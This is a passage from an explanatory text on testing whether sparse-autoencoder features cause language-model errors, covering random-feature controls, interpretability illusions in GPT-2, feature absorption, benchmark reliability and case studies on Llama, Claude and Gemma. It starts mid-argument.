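$$0.5 - 0.3 = +0.2$$

and the answer is still wrong, because the margin is now −0.7. Without the comparison, the experimenter would credit the feature with an effect two and a half times as large.

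A random ablation can help because disturbing a model often makes it less confident in its answer, which raises negative margins and lowers positive ones. Running the same edit on date questions that the model gets right can test for this. If the margin falls there by about as much as it rises on the failures, the edit is probably just reducing the model's confidence.

The comparison features must be active, since ablating an inactive one has no effect. If half of the random features had been inactive, their average effect would have been about +0.15 and the specific effect would have looked like +0.35. The comparison features should also be active on about as many tokens as the tested feature and receive edits of similar size.

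Matching too closely can hide a real cause, though. For one measurement, Danilov and colleagues compared each feature with 40 random SAE features and subtracted the effect they expected from the similarity between the feature's direction and the direction they were measuring. This isolates what the later layers add. In a margin test, the same subtraction could remove a real cause, since a feature may produce a wrong answer precisely because its direction points towards that answer.

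The average of the random features isn't enough either, because their spread matters. With 99 of them, of which 3 move the margin by at least +0.5, the probability of so high a rank by chance is

$$\frac{1 + 3}{1 + 99} = 0.04$$

If 30 of the random features have at least as large an effect as the selected feature, the p-value is 0.31, and the selected feature is unremarkable even though its effect is 0.2 above the average. This p-value is valid only if the experimenter chose the feature using other questions. If the experimenter chose the best of 20 candidates using the same questions, it would have to be compared with the best of 20 random features.

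A dose-response test repeats the comparison at several strengths. In the invented case, it might give these average changes in the margin:

| Share of the feature removed | Selected feature | Random active features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| 50% | +0.25 | +0.08 | +0.17 |
| 100% | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 200% (steered below zero) | +0.75 | +0.80 | −0.05 |

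The small edits give the strongest evidence here, because at 25% the selected feature has six times the effect of the others. The largest edit has the largest effect but provides no evidence about this feature. Someone who tested only that strength would either dismiss the feature or, without controls, attribute an effect of +0.75 to it. A real effect may level off or appear only above a threshold, but it should exceed the controls over some range of ordinary strengths.

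The experimenter should also report the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that become right. Suppose that ablating the selected feature corrects 30 of 200 failed questions (15%), and ablating a random active feature corrects 18 on average (9%). The gain specific to the selected feature is then 6 percentage points. The correction rate can't be calculated from the average change in margin. A mean change of +0.5 could come from +5 on a tenth of the questions and nothing on the rest, which might correct 20 answers. It could also come from +0.5 on every question, which corrects only those whose margins started between −0.5 and 0.

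Finally, the effect should hold when the prompt is reworded. Danilov and colleagues replaced "You are" in their role-playing prompts with "You're" or "Respond as", and discarded features that were no longer active in at least 40% of samples. This tests whether a feature still activates, but a causal claim also requires repeating the edit on the reworded prompts. If ablating the date feature helps with "3 May" but not with "the third of May", the feature may have more to do with digits than with dates.

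## Checking that the tested feature is what the model uses

Suppose ablating the date feature raises the margin on new questions, in several wordings, and by more than ablating comparable features does. The unmodified model may still fail for another reason, because an edit can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

### A successful edit through an unused route

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three activations and an output equal to $h_2 + h_3$. Input A produces the activations (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first activation differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for both inputs. The difference in outputs therefore comes entirely from the third activation.

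An experimenter who suspects the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ patches it from A into B:

$$h'_B = h_B + v\,v^\top(h_A - h_B) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1, just as if the input had been A. Yet the third activation hasn't changed. The patch picked up a difference in the first activation and wrote part of it into the second. Other edits to the same model expose the error:

| Edit | Activations | Output |
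|---|---|---|
| None, input A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| None, input B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Patch $v$ from A into B | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Patch only the first activation into B | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Patch only the second into B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Patch only the third into B | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Ablate $v$ in A | (1, −1, 1) | 0 |

Neither half of $v$ has an effect by itself. The last row is the most worrying because ablating $v$ also appears to work. The ablation pushes the second activation to −1, which cancels the third. A direction the model never uses can therefore pass both a patching test and an ablation test.

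### The dispute over GPT-2

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and argues that it occurs in real language models. A subspace here is a direction, or a small set of directions, in activation space. The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands something to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name.

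They looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients to find the direction that, when patched, best makes the model answer as if the names had come in the other order. They searched the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8 and, separately, the residual stream after layer 8, which is the running total of all the layers' outputs up to that point. The scores below are the share of the logit difference between the two names that a patch removes. A score above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

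| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's hidden layer has four times as many numbers as its output, so many changes to the hidden layer cancel out and don't affect the output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that cancels out in this way. If the MLP normally carried the signal, replacing its entire hidden activation should also have made the model less confident in the right name, but it made the model slightly more confident. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which removed any mechanism the MLP had learned.

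The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. Removing the ignored part of the direction hardly changed the result, and the heads known to send the signal write to this direction. The location also supports the finding, because earlier layers can pass information on only through the residual stream, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL. For 40 pairs of facts, they searched for a direction that would change the model's answer, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions often worked, but they failed when the part that the model ignores was removed. They also proved that each such patch has an equivalent edit to the MLP's weights, at least at the patched token, so an experimenter can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

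*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes both the label "illusion" and the evidence for it. (Atticus Geiger, a developer of DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.) It argues that removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output can make a sound direction look wrong. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, an input $x$ produces three hidden activations, $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. Both sides agree that the third carries the signal. Patching it from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives the correct output of 5. But part of this direction lies along a change that leaves the output the same, which is raising the third activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1. Without that part, the patch gives only 1.8.

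That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. Rescaled to unit length, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the direction gives 5 again. But then the misleading direction, which combines the first two activations, also gives 5 with or without its ignored part. So in this network the test can't distinguish the sound direction from the misleading one at either scale. The second activation does distinguish them, because the sound patch leaves it at 0, its value on every natural input, while the misleading patch sets it to 2.

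Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch reversed the model's preference between the names on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can halve while the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The criticism is fair, but an experimenter who looked only at logit differences would have been misled in the way Makelov and colleagues describe. The criticism is weaker for the experiments on facts, where many of the patches did change the answer. Wu and colleagues object to those experiments because each direction was fitted and tested on the same pair of facts.

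Both sides concede a good deal. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main GPT-2 results, expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common, and call Makelov and colleagues' work "extremely valuable", but they prefer to describe such directions as facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues accept that patching directions can be sound. Their results suggest that the problem is worst when a direction is fitted to little data. They showed the problem in two settings and offer only an informal argument that it is widespread.

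The disagreement has limited importance for diagnosis, because neither side thinks that GPT-2 gets the order of the names from this MLP in ordinary runs. SAE features may also be less likely than DAS directions to mislead, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct natural activations, and learning a direction along which they never vary doesn't help with that. But picking the few features with the largest effects from a huge dictionary again makes misleading directions more likely to be chosen.

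### Checks on the unedited model

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a targeted edit with the predicted effect only moderate evidence for a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests of alternative routes, changes to the input's meaning, and controls for reconstruction error. Four checks would help in the date example.

The easiest check is whether the feature varies naturally between failures and matched successes. Minimal pairs are best for this, since repeated attempts at one question have identical activations until the model starts writing. If the date feature is equally strong in the version the model fails and the one it gets right, the feature can't explain the difference by itself. The experimenter also has to check that the part of the feature that later layers respond to varies. In the three-activation example, the direction $v$ passes the first check because its strength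 is $\sqrt{2}$ for A and 0 for B, but the part of $v$ that later layers respond to is the second activation, which never varies.

Changing something upstream of the feature is another useful test. If an attention head supposedly switches the date feature on, ablating that head should weaken the feature. The margin should then rise by about as much as it does when the experimenter weakens the feature directly by the same amount. A much larger rise would mean that the head also affects the margin in some other way.

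Blocking the downstream path tests how the effect reaches the output. If the date feature is thought to act through one late MLP, the experimenter can ablate the feature while holding that MLP's output at its value from the unedited run. If the margin still rises, the effect took another route. The experimenter should then leave the feature alone and, in an ordinary failing run, replace the MLP's output with its output on the matched success. If the MLP carries the failure, the margin should improve. In the three-activation example, holding the second activation at zero removes the patch's entire effect but changes nothing in an ordinary run, which shows that the patch acts through a route that is active only during the edit.

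Finally, the explanation should predict new failures before anyone runs the model, preferably where a rival explanation predicts something else. For example, if the feature is also active on software version numbers, the explanation predicts failures on questions about them, while an explanation based on calendar arithmetic does not.

### Several explanations can fit the same behaviour

More than one explanation may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many circuits, meaning parts of the network, that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly by themselves. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations of what its neurons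 compute.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and searching for neurons that match its intermediate steps. For a perfect match, changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network must always have the same effect on the answer. Two different algorithms matched perfectly, each with several different sets of neurons. So interventions didn't determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

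XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model takes far more varied inputs, but it also has far more parts that could make up a rival explanation, and nobody can check them all. We therefore can't tell from these results how many explanations would survive good tests in a large model.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. One option they discuss is to accept any explanation that predicts the behaviour or allows people to control it. This is reasonable for repairs if the remaining explanations all imply the same change. If one explanation is that a date feature causes the failure and another is that the addition after it does, the experimenter needs a question or an edit for which the two explanations predict different results.

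### Whether SAE features are suitable units

All these checks rely on the feature being one thing that the model either uses or doesn't. It may not be, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction of the model's activations and few active features, and these goals can divide the model's information in odd ways.

Feature splitting spreads a concept over several features, which is one reason to ablate related features together. Feature absorption is harder to spot. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, explains it with features for "starts with S" and for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature. The "starts with S" feature might then activate on 95% of words that begin with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

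Absorption can mislead an experimenter in two ways. Ablating the "starts with S" feature does nothing on the word "short", even if the model is using the first letter, because the "short" feature has absorbed that information. Ablating the "short" feature removes both the word and its first letter, so the experimenter may credit the wrong one. The same can happen with any category and its members, such as Asia and India.

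To detect absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe on the model's activations to predict a word's first letter. They look for words that the probe classifies correctly but the main SAE features miss. For each of these words, they check whether another feature supplies a large part of the probe's signal. The same comparison would work for dates if the experimenter has labelled examples.

A feature can also disappear when the wording changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token. In GPT-2, rare features stayed active under paraphrase 64.5% of the time when $k$ was 32, but only 49.7% when it was 128. The size of the dictionary made little difference. Common features were much more stable. Many rare features only just make the cutoff, so a small shift can let another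 feature replace them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may represent particular wording and ought to change with it. But a specialised weakness may well involve a rare feature, and the loss of that feature when a question is reworded doesn't show that the model has stopped using the information.

The dictionary also depends on the random starting values, the training texts and the settings. An SAE can't reliably learn a concept that rarely appears in its training texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an artificial test of settings with 128 known directions, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions with 20 active features allowed and 23.4% with 50. A useful check is to train a second SAE with a different random seed and look for the same feature, although a feature found in both can still have the wrong label.

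### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions were known. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, from a set of 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the directions were equally common. The failure therefore depends on the kind of SAE, but a good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are right.

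Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so there they compared trained SAEs with versions in which they kept part of the SAE at or near random values. One version had fixed random feature directions. Another had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature activates. A third could change its feature directions, but only if their cosine similarity to a random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

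| Test | Trained SAEs | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units. It doesn't show that SAE training achieves nothing, because all three baselines still train the rest of the SAE. The third baseline's directions also aren't fully random. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still contain a learned part of length 0.6, which is large enough to capture something useful.

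The editing result matters most for causal validation. The test copies selected feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. A training procedure selects the features from tens of thousands of directions, so it can probably put together an edit that works even if the model uses few of those directions.

Karvonen and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a real model generally scored much higher than SAEs trained on a model with random weights. This favours SAEs, because it shows that the scores depend on what a model has learned. The result is compatible with that of Korznikov and colleagues, who compare SAEs on the same model rather than across two models.

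The tests vary in quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench and found that two performed badly. Both check whether ablating features removes one concept and leaves others alone, which is close to what a diagnosis needs. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as male professors and female nurses, and tests whether ablating gender features makes it better at recognising professions. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether ablating the features for one class damages only that class's probe. When Chanin ablated 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training. On artificial data with known features, Spurious Correlation Removal tended to give better SAEs worse scores when Chanin ablated many features.

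Some scores also changed with the random seed of the evaluation. Five runs of Targeted Probe Perturbation on the same SAE, with 50 features ablated, gave an average score of 0.094. Scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from seed noise. For the most stable test, which trains probes on 113 datasets, a difference of only 0.004 to 0.008 was enough.

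Chanin then trained four similar variants of one SAE design, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably separated the variants, and 4 of those 7 were basic reconstruction measures. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. A developer who picks the SAE with the highest published score may therefore be picking one that scored well because of its random seed. The audit compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't count against a particular feature that has passed its own tests.

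### What SAEs may still be good for

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that critics and supporters of SAEs are often talking about different tasks. SAEs may be weaker than other methods at acting on a concept the researcher already knows, but they are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. *Position* suggests using SAEs in auditing, fairness and safety, and in the social and health sciences.

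SAEs can still be useful for finding weaknesses. A feature labelled "dates" can prompt a researcher to write minimal pairs with and without dates, and the result of that test doesn't depend on whether the feature is a natural unit. BehaviorBox used an SAE to suggest differences and then tested them on new text. But an SAE can't suggest concepts that its dictionary lacks, and the artificial tests indicate that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. A feature's usefulness in suggesting a test also doesn't show that the feature itself causes the failure.

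Neurons are an alternative unit that belongs to the model itself, so they don't change with an SAE's training seed and leave no reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues cite research that traced circuits through neurons to warn that a learned dictionary isn't the only possible basis for an explanation. The main objection to using neurons is that one neuron often plays several roles. Components larger than a neuron can also be too small a unit. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order signal in single attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8 and found that no head was enough to control the answer. The two most important heads together controlled it less than 20% of the time, compared with about 70% for the residual stream.

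An experimenter can test the date explanation without settling this question. One way is to find a direction without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on the undated versions of the minimal pairs from the average on the dated versions. If removing that direction on new questions corrects many of the same answers as ablating the SAE feature, and the checks on the unedited model also support the date explanation, the diagnosis no longer depends on a single SAE dictionary.

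## Three failures traced inside a model

The date example is invented, so its results could be made to fit the argument neatly. Researchers have also traced real failures, where the evidence is messier.

### Why Llama said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce published Monitor, an interface for inspecting a language model's neurons and switching them off. In one demonstration, Transluce's researchers asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and the model chose 9.11. Among the neurons that Monitor linked to this answer, some responded to Bible verses and others to the September 11 attacks. The model may have treated the decimals as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. When the researchers switched such neurons off, the model answered correctly.

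The demonstration shows that editing these neurons can change the output, which is the third of the five claims. To attribute the failure to the Bible neurons in particular, we would need to run the same test on other active neurons and show that the Bible neurons are less active when the unedited model gets the comparison right.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly chose 9.11 over 9.8 in one prompt format and correctly chose 9.8 in another. If the Bible neurons are equally active in both formats, they can't explain the difference by themselves. Sandoval did not repeat Transluce's test. He steered eight neurons that were more active in the failing format towards their values in the working one, but this never corrected the answer. He also found that format tokens made up 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in failing formats and 59.4%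 in the working one. Varying that share between 40% and 60% did not affect the error, so it seems to be another predictor that doesn't control the failure.

Copying the whole output of layer 10's attention step from a run in the working format into a failing run made the model choose 9.8. The same copy at layers 9 and 11 did not correct the answer. Copying layer 10's output in the other direction made the working format fail.

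This result warrants caution. The main text describes the question-and-answer format as always failing, but an appendix gives that format as the prompt that always works. The paper also says in one place that the repair needs all 32 attention heads in the layer, and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. A perfect split between even-numbered and odd-numbered heads would be very strange, because nothing in a model's design gives them different functions.

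The sample sizes are also less informative than they look. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but he ran the model at temperature 0, where it always writes the most probable token, so repeating one prompt 1,000 times adds little to running it once. Another table lists error rates such as 85% and 95% for models that he ran ten times each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

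There is also little evidence that the repair generalises. Before the edit, the model got only two of the five pairs of decimals wrong in the question-and-answer format. The edit corrected 9.8 against 9.11 but not 10.9 against 10.11. Sandoval describes this as success on 80% of the pairs, but the model had already answered the other three correctly. One of those three was 8.7 against 8.12. The Bible explanation does not easily explain that correct answer, because verse 8:12 also comes after verse 8:7. The idea that the model ignores the decimal point and compares 12 with 7 has the same problem.

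The model may also represent the right comparison internally while giving the wrong answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested models on comparing numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, but a linear probe of its activations identified the larger number 94.8% of the time. The models tested made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so this result does not replicate the 9.11 error.

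Yuchi and colleagues also tried to test whether a better internal comparison leads to better answers. They trained the models on the task, with and without an extra objective that rewards activations from which a probe can read the comparison. The extra objective raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 95.8%. They acknowledge that they didn't edit the representations in a running model, so they can't say how the model uses them.

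The 9.11 error is real for at least one comparison in some formats, and edits can change the answer. Nobody has shown that Bible verses cause the error in the unmodified model, and the only reported repair worked on one of the two pairs that needed it.

### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) traced several behaviours of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, including invented answers about people. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from sparse features much like those of an SAE. They used it to draw a graph for each prompt of which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They then tested the suspected links by changing features in the original model.

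The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The graphs suggest that declining is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question, and it stays active unless features that respond to familiar names suppress it.

This arrangement can go wrong when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact the user wants. The familiar name switches off the default, and the model guesses. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote.

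When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model claimed fairly consistently that he plays chess. Suppressing the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features had the same effect. This is good evidence for the third claim, because the explanation predicts the kind of wrong answer the model gave, a confidently named sport, whereas general disruption might have produced nonsense.

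There is also some evidence for the fourth claim, that the unmodified model works this way, since the features differ between familiar and unfamiliar names in ordinary runs. But the graphs depend on the substitute, which doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and they don't explain the model's attention patterns, which are taken as given. The researchers say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even there the method captures only a fraction of the computation. A handful of traced prompts is also too few to estimate what share of invented answers arises this way.

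The study doesn't include a repair. Weakening the familiarity signal might prevent some invented answers, but it would presumably also make the model decline questions it can answer.

### Multiple-choice errors in two Gemma models

Case studies like these start from a few striking prompts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead looked for features behind wrong answers in general. They used the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, with SAEs of two sizes at two layers of each model, and eight datasets:

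| Dataset | What it asks for | Accuracy, 1B | Accuracy, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 43.8% | 65.7% |
| TruthfulQA | The truth instead of a common misconception | 20.9% | 50.1% |
| HaluEval QA | The answer that a passage supports | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | The factual continuation of a Wikipedia text | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Med-HALT | Medical reasoning | 6.3% | 11.5% |
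| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 41.8% | 60.3% |
| SciQ | School science | 70.7% | 87.6% |
| FEVER | Whether a claim is supported, refuted or undecided | 33.8% | 53.2% |

These errors probably have more than one cause. The smaller model scored 33.8% on FEVER, about what it would get by guessing among the three options. On Med-HALT, which has four options, both models did far worse than guessing, so something must be drawing them towards wrong answers.

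Each question appeared in three prompt templates, with up to four orders of the options and three response formats: a letter alone, reasoning before the letter, or the letter before an explanation. This gave up to 36 versions of a question per model, and 1,472,694 prompts in all. The researchers used about 60% of the original questions to find features, 20% for validation and 20% for the final tests.

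They began with probes that predict from feature strengths whether an answer will be wrong. Such probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On test questions, the average was 0.715 for probes of the last prompt token, 0.662 for probes of the answer options, and 0.569 for probes of the question. So the features predict errors on new questions, but not very accurately.

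A later comparison in the paper makes this prediction look even less specific. A classifier built on 100 features chosen for their apparent influence on the answer reached 0.775, while classifiers built on 100 random active features reached 0.761. Information about likely errors therefore seems to be spread so widely that almost any 100 active features can predict them about as well. If so, a feature's usefulness for predicting errors is a poor reason to suspect that it causes them.

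### Screening out features that track the format

A feature might predict errors because it responds to a prompt template or a letter on which the model does badly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore gave every feature four artifact scores. Two of them use this formula, and the third is 1 minus the result of the same formula:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{A}_c - \bar{A})^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar{A})^2}$$

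Here $A_i$ is the feature's highest strength on prompt $i$, $\bar{A}$ is its average over all prompts, and $\bar{A}_c$ is its average over the $n_c$ prompts in category $c$. $\eta^2$ is the share of the feature's variation that the categories explain. If a feature has strength 10 whenever the correct option is A and 0 otherwise, the letter of the correct option explains all of the variation and $\eta^2$ is 1.

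- The letter score measures how far the feature follows the letter of the correct option when the same question appears with its options in different orders.
- The prompt score measures how far it follows the template, with the question and the order of the options held fixed.
- The permutation score is the share of the variation that remains among prompts with the same question and template, and so comes from reordering the options.
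- The text score is the feature's strongest link with the topic, the length of the text, the similarity of the options or the vocabulary.

The researchers converted each of a feature's four scores into a percentile among the features in the same setting, and rejected the feature if any percentile was above 0.80. For example, they rejected any feature that depended on the correct letter more than 90% of the others did, whatever its other scores were.

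Because the scores are percentiles, a fixed share of features must fail even if none of them depends much on format. Each score puts about 20% of features above the limit. If the four scores were unrelated, the share failing at least one would be

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

Nourbakhsh and colleagues say the score is relative and isn't the probability that a feature is contaminated. A feature that passes may still be contaminated, and 26 of the 55 features they finally edited still carried a warning about format or subject matter.

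The screen may also reject real causes. A model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, so some part of it has to turn the preferred option into "B". A feature that does this will usually follow the correct letter and change when the options move, so the screen will tend to reject it. If a model errs because it favours B, a search for features that don't depend on the format can't find the cause. The four scores also don't include item difficulty, though the text score may capture some of it.

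Among other conditions, candidates needed evidence from at least two datasets. This suits a search for general causes of error but would exclude causes that appear only on Med-HALT. The researchers started with 81,304 features from the last token, the question, the options and the model's written reasoning. Of these, 2,205 met all the conditions, and they kept the 300 with the strongest evidence.

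They narrowed the 300 to 55 with a shortcut called direct logit attribution:

$$C = A\, d^\top (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $A$ is the feature's strength and $d$ its direction, and each $u$ is the direction that raises the logit of one answer letter. If $C$ is positive, the feature points towards the correct letter, and if it is negative, towards the strongest wrong one. $C$ works best at the last prompt token, because the model computes the answer's logits from that token alone. A feature on the question's tokens has to reach the last token through attention in later layers, which may change its effect, so its $C$ is only a rough guide to what an edit will do.

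### What the single-feature edits did

For each feature in each setting, Nourbakhsh and colleagues took up to ten test prompts on which it was most active. They tested five edits to the feature on each prompt: setting it to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two and four standard deviations. As controls, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were also active. The model answered with only a letter. The table below shows the percentage of originally wrong answers that became right and the percentage of originally right answers that became wrong.

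| Tokens edited | Features | Edits | Average size of margin change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 (0.170%) | 17 (0.145%) |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 (0.013%) | 9 (0.119%) |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 (0.209%) | 19 (0.172%) |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 (0.111%) | 4 (0.056%) |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 (0.159%) | 9 (0.723%) |
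| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 (0.347%) | 22 (0.462%) |

Edits to the selected features on the question and options together changed the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for edits to random features. Edits to the selected features corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, more than three times the 0.058% for random ones. The 95% interval for the gap in correction rates runs from 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points, so the gap is probably not due to chance in the choice of features.

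But the advantage is fragile. The five edits to one feature on one prompt aren't independent, and a prompt that is close to flipping may flip under several of them. If we count each pair of feature and prompt once, the selected features corrected 14 of roughly 3,700 wrong answers (0.38%), and the random features corrected 8 of roughly 2,800 (0.29%). Among all the edits to the selected features, 35 corrected a wrong answer and 36 made a correct answer wrong.

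The larger margin changes come partly from differences in the size and setting of the edits. After adjusting for these, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a gap of 0.021 (interval −0.006 to 0.048) on the question and options together. The gap remained clear only on the options, at 0.049 (interval 0.014 to 0.084). At the last token, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones did.

Stronger edits had larger effects, but not in proportion. Raising a selected feature by four standard deviations instead of one increased the average change in margin from 0.164 to 0.268. The change grew at every step for 51.8% of pairs, only slightly more than the 46.6% for random features.

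Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the direction of the effects was not stable when they changed the kind of edit, the template or the order of the options. The average signed change in margin was +0.002 on the question and −0.005 on the options. These averages are weak evidence by themselves because they combine ablation with strengthening, which should have opposite effects if a feature is consistent. The comparison with random features is better evidence. When the template or the order changed, the selected features were not detectably more likely than random ones to keep the sign of their effect. For instance, a feature that favours position B helps when the right answer is at B and hurts when it moves to C. A feature that carried a misconception about the subject should keep favouring the same wrong option wherever that option appears.

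The researchers also edited 22 features on the text of the correct option or of the strongest wrong one. Choosing where to edit requires the answer key, so nobody could use this method to repair a model in practice. Even with the answer key, 6 edits corrected a wrong answer and 14 made a correct answer wrong.

### Large margin changes without more corrections

For comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method that uses SAE features to detect hallucinations. Their version uses direct logit attribution to pick 100 features at the last prompt token, then trains a classifier on them to recognise wrong answers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.775. It gave some weight to 711 different features, but 679 (95.5%) failed the artifact criterion in every setting where the classifier used them.

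The criterion rejects 95.5% of HalluSAE's features, far more than the 59% it would reject if the four scores were unrelated, so the two sets of features really do differ. Some of the rejected features may still help explain errors, because the criterion rejects letter-selecting features along with irrelevant ones. The HalluSAE features that the researchers edited were also typically active on 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the selected features.

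Editing these features changed the margin by an average of 1.76 in absolute value, about eleven times as much as editing the selected features at the same token. But it corrected only 0.332% of wrong answers, about the same as editing random features. The average signed change was −0.275, away from the right answer.

Such a large change corrected so few answers partly because edits went in both directions, but the starting margins also matter. Although the margin moved by 1.76, the probability of the right answer changed by only about half a percentage point on average. If there are two options and the margin is −8, for example, an edit of +1.76 raises the probability of the right answer from about 0.03% to 0.2%, and the model still gets the question wrong. Such cases must be common, because the smaller model gave its strongest wrong answer a probability of at least 70% on 52.0% of test prompts,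 and the larger model did so on 39.3%.

Corrections are therefore rare partly because of the questions tested. An average shift of 0.187 can correct only answers that were already close to changing, even if the feature contributes to the error. Editing wrong answers with margins just below zero would be more informative, as would reporting how much of the missing margin each edit restored.

### Do the features reflect competition between answers?

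Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect "context-dependent answer competition rather than the mechanism of incorrect answer errors". The experiments support the narrower claim that editing any one of the selected features alone doesn't dependably correct these models. They don't rule out that the features help produce the errors.

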